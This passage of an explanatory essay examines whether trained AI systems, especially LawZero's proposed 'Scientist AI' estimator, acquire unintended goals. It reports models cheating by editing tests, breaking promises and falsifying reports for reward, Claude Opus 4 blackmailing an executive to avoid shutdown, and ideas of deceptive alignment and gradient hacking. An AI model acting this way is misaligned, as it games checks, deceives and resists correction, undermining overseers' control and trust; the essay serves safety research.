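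The main experiment used four saved stages, or checkpoints, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to documents about what anyone wanted.

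The researchers then tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time, so most of the change came from the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A test in which models could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

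Two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided an independent check. Both had learned through reward to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one of the style choices, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

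Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal representation of an environment differs depending on how easily the environment can be cheated. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model was using the representation to earn reward, even when it wrote no reasoning about a grader.

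The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and it may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This negative result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. Together, the two studies support the claim that reward can make a model seek approval, but not the claim that it usually does.

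Reward-seeking is the best evidence here of a goal acquired in training, because the model chooses an output for the approval it will bring. It is an unusual case of inner misalignment because the model's goal, high reward, is very close to the base objective that training selected for. The mismatch is mainly between that goal and what the developers meant the reward to measure.

### How reward spreads a trait

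Turner's point that selecting for reward does not specifically favour reward as a goal does not explain why a model would come to seek reward. One approach, based on population genetics, treats a behaviour like a gene that becomes more or less common over generations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this approach to predict how a language model's behaviour will change during reinforcement learning.

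In the type of training it describes, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the "advantage" of each attempt is how much better than average it scored. Training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage of Ā, then one round of training changes the behaviour's log-weight by

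Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Advantages average zero over all attempts, so the log-weight of not showing the behaviour changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Let g be the difference in average advantage between attempts with the behaviour and attempts without it. Then Ā = (1 − π)g, and the log-odds of the behaviour, L, change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π).

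A behaviour spreads if g is positive, but slowly while it is rare. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts in one attempt in 1,000 takes about nine times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts in one in 100. A behaviour that never occurs cannot spread. Beam's developers fitted the constant to one training run, reused it for others, and reported results from 318 runs. Predictions were more accurate when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage.

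An essay called *Physics of RL* applies similar dynamics to reward-seeking. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about how to obtain reward, s its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is

ps + (1 − p)l.

Training favours reward-seeking while s is greater than l. But task-specific skills also improve during training, which raises l. If l reaches s while p is still tiny, reward-seeking may never become common.

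More varied training can favor reward-seeking over task-specific skills. Reward-seeking, such as working out what a test script checks, is useful in almost any coding task, whereas knowing the quirks of one software library is useful in only a few. If reward-seeking carries over between environments and task-specific skills do not, each added environment strengthens reward-seeking everywhere but improves only the skill specific to that environment. In the *Physics of RL* model, reward-seeking comes to dominate once there are enough environments, and the rarer it is at the start, the more environments it takes.

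This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that reward-seeking and task-specific skill develop separately. In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that reward-seeking may depend on task-specific skill, in which case training might not favour it. Another noted that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking.

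Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, presents a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can measure which pressure caused a change instead of relying on qualitative arguments. The team tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

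If *Physics of RL* is right that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, such training is a less reliable remedy than the CoinRun results suggest. In CoinRun, moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, so the agent can learn from the reward which one to pursue. No such change can separate seeking reward from doing what earns reward, and adding environments may only make reward-seeking more useful.

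### Reward and prediction

In all the experiments on goals that nobody specified, researchers trained the systems by rewarding outcomes. An agent's output changes something, such as its position in a game or the result of a software test, and that change determines the reward used to update the agent's parameters. Training therefore strengthens computations that anticipate an output's effects, including whether a grader will accept it.

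An estimator's loss compares its answer with the truth. If the answer does not affect the truth, anticipating the answer's effects can't lower the loss, so the loss creates no pressure to strengthen that ability or any preference that uses it. The equation above strictly applies only to reinforcement learning, but in its terms, a leaning towards some outcome would have a g of zero if it never affected a scored answer. It would have a negative g if it made scored answers less accurate. This is a substantial reason to expect less goal drift in an estimator than in an agent. The argument does not cover predictions that change what they predict, and it does not rule out a leaning that never affects a scored answer.

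The contrast also weakens if engineers build an estimator from an existing language model, as LawZero plans to do in the short term for a guardrail. Developers commonly train these models with rewards after teaching them to predict text, so the estimator could start with a tendency to seek approval.

None of these experiments tests whether a system trained only to predict comes to steer outcomes. The chess network is the closest case, but the researchers tested it for look-ahead and did not check whether its answers were biased towards bringing about some result in the world.

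The method of Højmark and colleagues suggests one way to run such a test. Researchers could train two copies of an estimator on documents that differ only in the effect of a high danger estimate for a chemical plant. One set would say that a high estimate closes the plant, and the other that it keeps the plant open. Researchers would then ask both copies how likely it is that a valve inspected last year was faulty at the time. The estimate can't affect whether the valve was faulty, so disinterested copies should give the same probability. If the copies had the goal of keeping the plant open, the one trained to expect that a high estimate closes it should give a lower probability than the other. Equal answers would be weaker evidence than different ones, because the copies might not have absorbed the documents or might have recognised the test.

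## Would a system trained only to predict start to plan?

Training on fixed records never rewards a system for influencing the world, but some writers expect a capable predictor to try anyway. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, sets out the argument. It uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues its objective by considering a very wide range of actions without ruling any out, which could include giving manipulative answers or hacking the computer it runs on.

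The post begins with a simpler worry. A model whose score depends on how well it predicts a camera's input could get a perfect score by seizing the camera and blanking it forever. The obvious fix is to train the model on recorded data and never act on its outputs during training, so that it never learns to manipulate anyone. The main argument applies even with this fix, and runs roughly as follows:

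1. Predicting hard things well takes constant choices about what to compute, such as which inputs to attend to, which line of reasoning to follow and when to stop.
2. Training tunes these choices to make predictions more accurate, so together they work like the choices of something that pursues accuracy.
3. A predictor acquires general reasoning ability only because using it improves accuracy, so the ability comes already harnessed to that objective.
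4. A sufficiently general predictor will know that people act on its predictions after training. It will also be able to work out how to get more computing power or make future questions easier.
5. The natural way for it to generalise is to use these new options as it used the old ones, in pursuit of accuracy.

The author accepts that this doesn't necessarily follow and offers the last step only as a default assumption. The first step is hard to dispute, and the look-ahead in Leela's chess network suggests that training on predictions can produce sophisticated computation. The second step holds only in a weak sense. For example, a reader's eye movements are finely tuned to understanding the text, but the process that controls them doesn't search for other ways to understand it, such as phoning the writer.

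In the last step, the system goes from choosing computations to choosing actions in the world, and it can also go from pursuing accuracy on the current answer to pursuing accuracy on later ones. Getting more computing power might help with the current answer, but making future questions easier helps only with later ones.

### The gradient reply

A commenter on the post objects that training works against any tendency to make one prediction worse so that later ones will be easier. The worse prediction raises the loss, so gradient descent weakens the part of the network responsible. The calculation leaves out the later benefit, so nothing offsets the penalty.

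For example, suppose one event this year and another next year each have a 70% chance of happening. Answering 0.7 both times gives an expected squared error of 0.21 per event, or 0.42 in total. Now suppose that answering 0.9 this year would lead people to do something that made next year's event certain. The expected error would then be 0.25 this year and zero next year, when the system could answer 1, so the total would fall to 0.25. A process that compared whole histories would favour the distorted answer of 0.9. Gradient descent on recorded data would not, because it treats next year's outcome as fixed. At 0.9 the slope of this year's expected loss is 0.4, which moves the answer back towards 0.7, and the gradient has no term for the answer's effect on next year's event to offset this.

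The commenter also puts the point formally. Write L_m(μ) for the average loss of predictor μ in a world where people use predictor m. Training changes μ to lower L_m(μ) while m stays fixed. A system that steered the world would instead lower L_μ(μ), where changing the predictor changes the world too. If developers keep retraining on fresh data, the commenter suggests that the process tends to reduce

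L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min_m L_μ(m),

which is the gap between the predictor's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve in the same world. Making the world easier to predict lowers both terms, so it does little to close the gap. The author points out that a predictor could also close the gap by filling its inputs with noise, since no other predictor could then do better. The commenter replies that training would not settle there. As long as the inputs still contained some pattern, the next update would favour predicting the pattern over adding more noise.

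The author's main answer is that the argument assumed recorded data from the start. A consequentialist inside the network would behave like an honest predictor throughout training, at first because it knew no better way to be accurate and later because it knew it was being trained. It would never give up accuracy, so gradient descent would have nothing to penalise.

The commenter responds that this argument assumes a finished schemer and, like Demski's, would apply equally well to a network that predicts well in training and then crashes. Gradient descent would have to pass through imperfect schemers before it could produce a perfect one, and the imperfect ones would sometimes mistake training for real use, distort an answer and get corrected. The commenter concedes that these corrections would also encourage better concealment, but thinks a network could more easily learn not to plan at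 all than to plan without getting caught.

A goal that does not reduce accuracy in training escapes the gradient reply. But nothing in training directly favors such a goal either, so the argument no longer explains where the goal came from. The goal of accuracy is the exception, because pursuing it improves scored answers throughout training. The gradient reply therefore does not apply to a system that aims to make its current answer accurate and has so far had only one way to do so. Whether that system would try other ways depends on what it represents as its options.

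### Planning an answer and planning its effects

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, discuss this question while examining six arguments that imitation learners could cause human extinction. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do in a given situation and then does it. Michael Cohen is also a co-author of LawZero's formal paper, and Marcus Hutter works at Google DeepMind. They argue that imitation learners are probably safe because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would obviously be a bad imitation. This argument doesn't apply to an estimator, which isn't trained to behave like a person, but several of the six arguments for danger do.

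Cohen and Hutter discuss what they call the attention director argument, which comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and is close to the LessWrong argument. The argument is that part of the system directs its attention towards making an accurate prediction, and control over humanity's resources would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter consider two models this part could have of what its choices affect. In the simple model, they affect only the computation in progress, and nothing after it matters. In the more complicated model, they affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Everything that has happened so far fits the simple model, so a system that favours simple explanations has little reason to adopt the other.

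Cohen and Hutter argue that the complicated model would need more than the knowledge of Earth and its computers that a good predictor already has. A description of Earth contains only the choice that the system actually makes. To compare options, the system must also represent what each of the other choices would have done, which that description doesn't include. The system would also be unlikely to have past examples of a computation's accidental physical side effects to learn from, because engineers build computers to prevent them.

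The attention director argument also applies to estimators, because they must choose what to compute. The rebuttal is convincing for a network that computes in isolation, but weaker for a system that uses tools, because running a program can affect the world before the answer is finished. An estimator asked whether a website will be offline tomorrow could make "yes" correct by overloading the site. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow tool calls only to reduce error on the current question, and want any component that learns to select them to be scored by whether the training loss falls. Because that loss depends on a fixed dataset, overloading a website can't improve it. Scoring tool calls by whether live forecasts came true would bring the problem back, and they say their safety argument doesn't cover training on such feedback.

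LawZero's guardrail further weakens the rebuttal. As a guardrail, the estimator has to predict the effects of releasing answers, so it learns much of the link between outputs and the world that Cohen and Hutter consider missing. But there is still no reason for it to use those predictions to choose its answer. Separate code, with rules that people can inspect, decides whether to release the answer.

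Another of the six, the rational subroutine argument, starts from the fact that a system that can simulate people planning must be able to plan, a point Yudkowsky made in 2023. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the planning routine then finds that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its goals. They reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and that its output is only a plan. It might work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but nothing would happen until something sent them. The argument also applies to estimators, since they have to predict people who plan. The rebuttal is strong here, because an estimator would use such a plan only to set a probability.

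An estimator plans an answer when it chooses which computations to run to find an accurate probability. It plans the effects of an answer when it chooses which probability to return based on what each would bring about. If an estimator is asked whether rail workers will strike, it might trace the union's options and the company's likely responses in detail before returning 0.6, which is planning an answer. If it returned 0.4 because a lower forecast would calm the negotiations, it would be planning effects. An estimator good enough to be useful will probably plan answers, but that doesn't mean it will plan their effects. The main complication is that a forecast can change the event it is about, so even an estimator that aims only for accuracy could have a reason to influence the event.

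Language models show the same distinction on a small scale. They predict text one token at a time, but *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) explains that training also adjusts the computation at earlier tokens to reduce errors on later ones. Ordinary training can therefore reward computation that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little of this preparation in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found a similar trend in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that planned represented a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it instead of "a". When completing rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

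These results qualify the gradient reply, because training can reinforce an earlier computation that improves later predictions in the same passage. But a wrong prediction can't make later words easier to predict, because the training text is already written. Even in these cases, training rewards planning the answer but not planning its effects.

### Arguments that depend on the data

The researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn to "achieve X in the best possible way" because this is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter call this the simplicity of optimality argument and reply that the data rule it out, because no person has ever taken over the world to make sure of achieving some other goal. A model in which people act normally in most situations but optimally in a few would also describe the data clumsily.

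This is a good reply for imitators, but not for estimators. An estimator could learn either to return the probability that the evidence supports or to make the returned probability accurate by any means. The LessWrong post warns that predicting well "without doing any weird stuff" is a less simple concept than it sounds. Both ideas fit recorded data equally well, because an answer given in training can't change a record. Protection has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the estimator having little reason to represent actions in the world among its options.

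The character destiny argument comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, who considers it plausible but not likely. In it, an imitator comes to treat its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, predicts that the AI in the story will take over, and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would rarely have reason to treat its outputs this way unless a user deliberately set up such a story. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover but can't write a working plan for one. The second point weakens if the training text includes plans written by AI systems more capable than people. An estimator is less exposed to this problem because it estimates the probability of a statement instead of continuing a story.

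Paul Christiano proposed in 2016 that some explanations of a predictor's data might involve intelligent beings who produce the data to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian demon argument, and answer that a simpler explanation would generate the same data without the beings. Christiano's argument also applies to estimators, because a Bayesian posterior gives weight to every explanation in its range that fits the data. But the argument concerns the target of training, so the problem would remain even if the network never formed a goal. The rebuttal is plausible but hard to check, because it depends on which of two explanations is simpler, and nobody can write out either in full.

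### Could a goal protect itself from training?

The sixth argument is Hubinger and colleagues' case for deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in the original paper involve reinforcement learning and do not show that an imitator could become deceptively aligned. They also doubt that a deceptive optimiser would form the necessary beliefs. It would have to expect to still exist after the next update and to affect the outside world one day, but it only ever deals with a single computation that soon ends.

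This doubt is weaker for an estimator whose data describe how developers train and use AI systems. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, documents about what a grader rewarded changed how models behaved, so a model can apply such information to its own situation. But those models had already undergone reinforcement learning, and an estimator might not use what it knows in the same way.

Cohen and Hutter's better objection is that training would tend to repurpose the parameters a network needs for deception. A deceptive network needs one part to work out the accurate answer and another to decide whether to output it. During training the decision is always yes, which they point out requires no computation. Gradient descent would therefore tend to repurpose the deciding part for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. Sharing parameters between the two parts might only slow this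 down. Similarly, if a network learned to identify both pictures and music, and training then continued with pictures alone, it would get worse at identifying music. Cohen and Hutter say the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers design the network. It also doesn't establish how quickly the deciding part would fade, and training might end first.

A deceptive network might try to stop its goal from fading. Evan Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* introduced that term for a network deliberately acting to steer its own updates. For example, the network might make its performance depend on keeping its goal. Any small change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would not change the goal.

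Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) gives several reasons to doubt that this would work. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter according to that parameter's effect on the loss, including the parameters that carry out the gradient hacking. It also follows only the immediate effect on the loss, so a network can't preserve a goal that raises the loss now by lowering the loss later. Real training is less exact, because engineers cap very large updates and average over batches of examples, and because the loss is so flat in some regions that parameters barely move. Conjecture accepts that these imperfections might let a goal survive for a long time, but expects engineers to be able to monitor most of them. Better optimisation would reduce them while also making the network more capable.

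Others are less sceptical of the idea. In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022), Richard Ngo doubts that a network could create new places for training to get stuck, but thinks it might influence training for a while. Even a temporary effect could matter if it lasted until people began using the system. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) summarises an attempt to construct an example of gradient hacking by hand, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

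*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) offers indirect evidence. Researchers have optimised networks to resist further training on example answers. They had far more control over this process than a network would have over its own training, yet several hundred steps of ordinary training still undid the resistance. The post covers only training on example answers and systems of roughly human ability, and it reports no evidence that a real model has protected itself in this way.

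Most of these doubts assume that the network can't influence its training data. In reinforcement learning it can, because its own outputs determine what training reinforces. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) discusses whether one of Anthropic's models reinforced its own good values this way. An estimator trained from scratch on fixed records can't do this, but one adapted from an existing language model might inherit a goal that earlier reinforcement learning had entrenched. A commenter on the 2026 post about resistance warns that if the goal showed itself only in rare circumstances, engineers might need to know what triggers it before they could train it away.

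## Goals copied from the training text

Training on fixed records gives an estimator no reward to seek, but most of those records would be text that people wrote for their own purposes, and a system can pick up those purposes by learning to predict the text. Suppose a language model reads the first half of an email from someone selling a used car. The next sentence depends on what the seller wants and what the seller would rather not mention, so a model that predicts such emails well needs some representation of the seller's aims. Software can then finish the email by repeatedly picking a word at random according to the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. The result is a sales pitch for the car. If the software sends it, the seller's aim affects the world, although nothing in training rewarded the model for selling anything.

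The aim belongs to the character whose words the model is continuing, so a different opening text would bring out a different aim. The aim is more persistent when developers train a model to play the same character in every conversation, as they do with AI assistants. What the training text suggests about AI assistants can then affect everything the model does.

Flattery and salesmanship in human writing could carry over into an estimator's risk estimates, even though an estimator doesn't write emails. This would happen if, when asked for the probability that a plan is safe, it gave the probability that a person would say the plan is safe.

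### Learning to misbehave from examples and stories

The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave misaligned answers to these questions. The paper uses the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour. Reward hacking can cause a similar spread, but this model was trained only to copy examples.

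In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model seems to have learned more from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it than from the code itself.

LawZero cites a related Anthropic finding that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes AI systems more likely to behave that way. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment of this kind. They used a language model to write two sets of fictional documents, one about a Claude that often cheats for reward and one about a Claude that never does. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. The largest model in one series cheated on 4.7% of test tasks before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after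 training on the second. With the first set, the share of its responses that included reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%.

The training used a large amount of text, about 150 million tokens repeated three times, and one model in the series did not cheat more. Realistic assistant training afterwards removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as overwriting the tests that check code. But some of the influence may have remained without showing. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to be helpful, which left very little reward-seeking, and then trained them in a toy environment that encouraged cheating. The models that had earlier been trained on text about a cheating Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

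In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. Documents added to the training text made up about 1% of it and covered the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the last.

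| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is only weak evidence that bad stories give a model bad aims. The rise also didn't carry over to other scenarios. The fall after filtering is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm. Good stories had by far the largest effect, and it lasted. After identical assistant training, and with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with added bad stories also chose it less often than the ordinary one, perhaps because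 later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly. Good stories did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

These were small models choosing between two written options, which is quite different from pursuing a goal. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about a much larger model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional company's email that an executive who was about to shut down an AI system was having an affair, and resorted to blackmail. Anthropic thinks such behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil. It also found that training on fictional stories about admirable AIs improved the model's behaviour, even though the stories were very different from the tests. This supports the view that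 stories can shape a model, but it doesn't prove that text about evil AI caused the blackmail.

### How contextualisation works

LawZero's remedy, contextualisation, turns every training record into either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proved statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, where and when they said it, and whether they were making a claim. For example, rewriting "Hello!" as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" turns a greeting, which is neither true nor false, into a statement that is one or the other. Communication acts are the default, even for the claims in a scientific paper.

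Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, which stated in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The contextualised record contains only the true statement that the society made this claim in 2025. The claim itself is a separate statement, and no record establishes whether it is true. It is a latent variable, so the estimator has to infer its probability from how well it helps to explain the records.

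The generator brings this second statement into training. Whenever a record reports that a source claimed X, the generator must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. It can add others, such as the source's motives. The estimator then estimates how probable each explanation is and how well it accounts for the record. There are too many explanations to consider them all, so the generator has to pick a few relevant ones.

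A simplified case shows how training can reach a statement that no record contains. Let p be the estimator's probability that X is true, a the probability that the source would claim X if it were true, and b the probability that the source would claim X if it were false. The estimator's probability for the record is then

pa + (1 − p)b.

If the loss is −ln of this number, its slope with respect to p is

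−(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If the source is more likely to claim X when X is true, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises p. The slope is zero if the source would claim X either way, because a then equals b, and the estimator learns nothing about X from the record. Suppose a careful laboratory has a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, and p starts at 0.5. If the laboratory claims X, the probability of X by Bayes' rule is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. A claim that a society would make whether or not it was true does not change p, and measurements of the Earth's motion lower it.

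In this simple case, the loss alone would keep pushing p towards 1. LawZero's objective must instead settle at the posterior, which also depends on the prior. The estimator must also learn a and b by comparing each source's claims with measurements and with other sources. If training scored only reports of what sources said, "X is true" would receive no gradient in subjects without factual records.

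Sorting errors could be serious because the posterior treats every factual observation as certain. If the software filed a false claim as a factual observation, no later evidence could overturn it. A false claim filed as a communication act does much less damage, which is a good reason to make that category the default. Bengio and colleagues also recommend checks for suspicious records and more cautious answers where errors are likely.

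### What contextualisation blocks

An estimator trained on contextualised data could still learn to imitate the goal-directed or deceptive patterns in human writing. Bengio and colleagues argue that such data keep all the information needed to predict the next word, and that a good estimator could in principle do so. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that asking the estimator what somebody would say gives the same result as asking a language model. LawZero's claim that contextualisation ensures the estimator "never learns to imitate" these patterns is therefore too strong. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that training on human data leads back to an AI that can play a malicious character. The estimator does have that ability, but contextualisation adds a way to ask it questions without using the ability.

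Whether this is enough depends on what the system does with its answers. The documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment already described cheating in the third person, and the models still cheated more, because they were playing the character in the documents. Labelling each document with its author might not have prevented that. An estimator asked factual questions has no character to play. It might conclude from the same documents that AI systems often cheat, and give a higher probability to the statement that a particular AI system cheated. That conclusion could be wrong, since the documents were fictional, but it would be a belief about AI systems rather than a goal.

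### Would "X is true" mean more than "people would say X"?

Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the training data would be communication acts, so the data would rarely confirm directly that a claim is true. The estimator might learn to treat "X is true" as equivalent to "people would say X". It would then answer factual questions as an imitator would, and contextualisation would have achieved little.

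Bengio and colleagues rely on two assumptions to avoid this. The first is that, with enough data, the best explanations will usually include facts about the world, because one fact can account for many records. A compound's toxicity, for example, explains warnings in several languages, hospital reports and laboratory measurements, whereas a theory about what people say would have to explain each separately. The second is that the estimator will interpret factual statements as people intend them. Paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements all constrain what a statement can mean, so a wrong reading should fit some of them badly.

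Contradictions rule out the crudest misreading of "X is true", which is "somebody says X". The probabilities that X is true and that X is false must add up to 1. But on a disputed question, somebody almost certainly says X and somebody else almost certainly denies it, so the probabilities of those two events add up to nearly 2. A subtler misreading, "well-informed people would agree that X", is harder to exclude because it is nearly as consistent as truth and explains records across languages just as compactly. It differs from truth mainly where well-informed people share a mistake. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until researchers traced many of them to a bacterial infection. An estimator trained on the medical writing of the time would have needed biopsies or trial results to tell truth from agreement, and there may be no comparable evidence for questions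 about people's motives.

Bengio and colleagues present both assumptions as premises that engineers should test. They suggest asking about the same claim in factual form and as a communication act, checking that answers stay the same after rewording and translation, and trying subjects in which factual records are rare. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of latent variables might drift, and that this can't be completely ruled out. Bengio suggested comparing those meanings with an ordinary language model's. This would catch an estimator that used words strangely, but could miss one whose answers tracked agreement instead of truth, because the language model was also trained on what people say. A harder test would use a consensus that later proved wrong. Researchers could keep the raw measurements in the training data, remove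 everything that drew the new conclusion from them, and see whether the estimator favored the old consensus or the new conclusion.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system might also have information that it doesn't report. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, the system's internal model might represent the theft even though the footage looks normal. Developers can train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using cases they can check. The system could learn to report either what its internal model represents or what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both methods give the right answer in every case people can check, so they would score equally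 well in training.

LawZero's design helps because its latent variables are sentences, which people can read and ask about. The estimator's probabilities for the explanations also affect the final answer. A plausible explanation that didn't support the answer would make the probabilities inconsistent, which raises the loss. But Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network's internal values could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses.

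They aim for a weaker property, which they call epistemic caution. The estimator may hold back information, but it should rarely be confident when the posterior is not. For a chosen margin ρ, the estimator fails if its probability is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior's is below 1 − ρ, or if the equivalent happens near zero. If ρ is 0.1, answering 96% when the posterior is 85% is a failure. A guardrail could use this property by treating every unconfident answer as a reason to withhold. Future harm is seldom certain either way, so the guardrail's query would be whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a given range, which has a definite answer even if it is hard to compute.

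Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become rare as training continues, but the proof assumes most of what it concludes. A failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the estimator and the posterior, and they assume that the estimator converges to the posterior on almost all the questions it will meet in use. Rare failures could still do serious harm if they occurred on safety questions. The result also doesn't establish how the estimator interprets a statement, so an estimator that treated "true" as meaning "agreed upon" could be confidently wrong. For an estimator that hides a goal behind plausible explanations, they rely instead on the argument that training is very unlikely to find one.

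### Learning causes without acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that no amount of passive data would teach an estimator what causes what. If people who take a drug recover more often, the drug may help, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. For any two quantities,

P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

so a model in which x causes y can fit the records exactly as well as one in which y causes x. An agent could change x and see whether y changed, but the estimator never acts. One commenter replied that simple assumptions help, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that a system relying on human descriptions would be an index of existing knowledge and not a scientist.

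The criticism is right about bare correlations, but the records an estimator passively receives can still come from experiments. People who had no part in a randomised trial can learn from its results whether a drug works. The formal paper also excludes causes that come after their effects and favours shorter theories, which further narrows the choice of models. When several models still fit, the posterior divides its probability among them, so the estimator should be uncertain rather than wrong.

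This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the guardrail, because there are few precedents for predicting what releasing an answer will cause. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how well lessons from these small situations would carry over to a widely used system.

### The state of the work in late 2026

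The formal paper, from July 2026, lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm and leaves its assumptions about meaning for future experiments to test. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

Bengio and colleagues explain only briefly why the full design does not start from an existing language model. Their safety argument requires the estimator to learn what factual statements mean from a large contextualised dataset. A language model has already learned from raw text, in which facts and claims look alike, and further training might change its answers without changing what it takes "true" to mean. The experiments on stories about AI give a stronger reason. Tice and colleagues found that tendencies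 from early training can survive later training, and Hu and colleagues found that one could be almost undetectable until later training brought it out.

Training from scratch takes a lot of computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on H100s, a high-end AI chip, and they were far smaller than leading systems. LawZero would also have to contextualise the entire dataset. Experiments that start from an existing language model would take fewer resources, and could still show whether LawZero's objective and data make such a model safer or better at reasoning. But if the 2027 guardrail starts that way, as LawZero's short-term plan proposed, its performance will provide little evidence about whether contextualisation stops a system from copying goals in the first place. Researchers could test this more directly with a small version of Tice and colleagues' experiment.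 They could train two models from scratch on the same text, contextualise it for only one of them, and check whether stories about misaligned AI still affected that model's estimates of unrelated risks.

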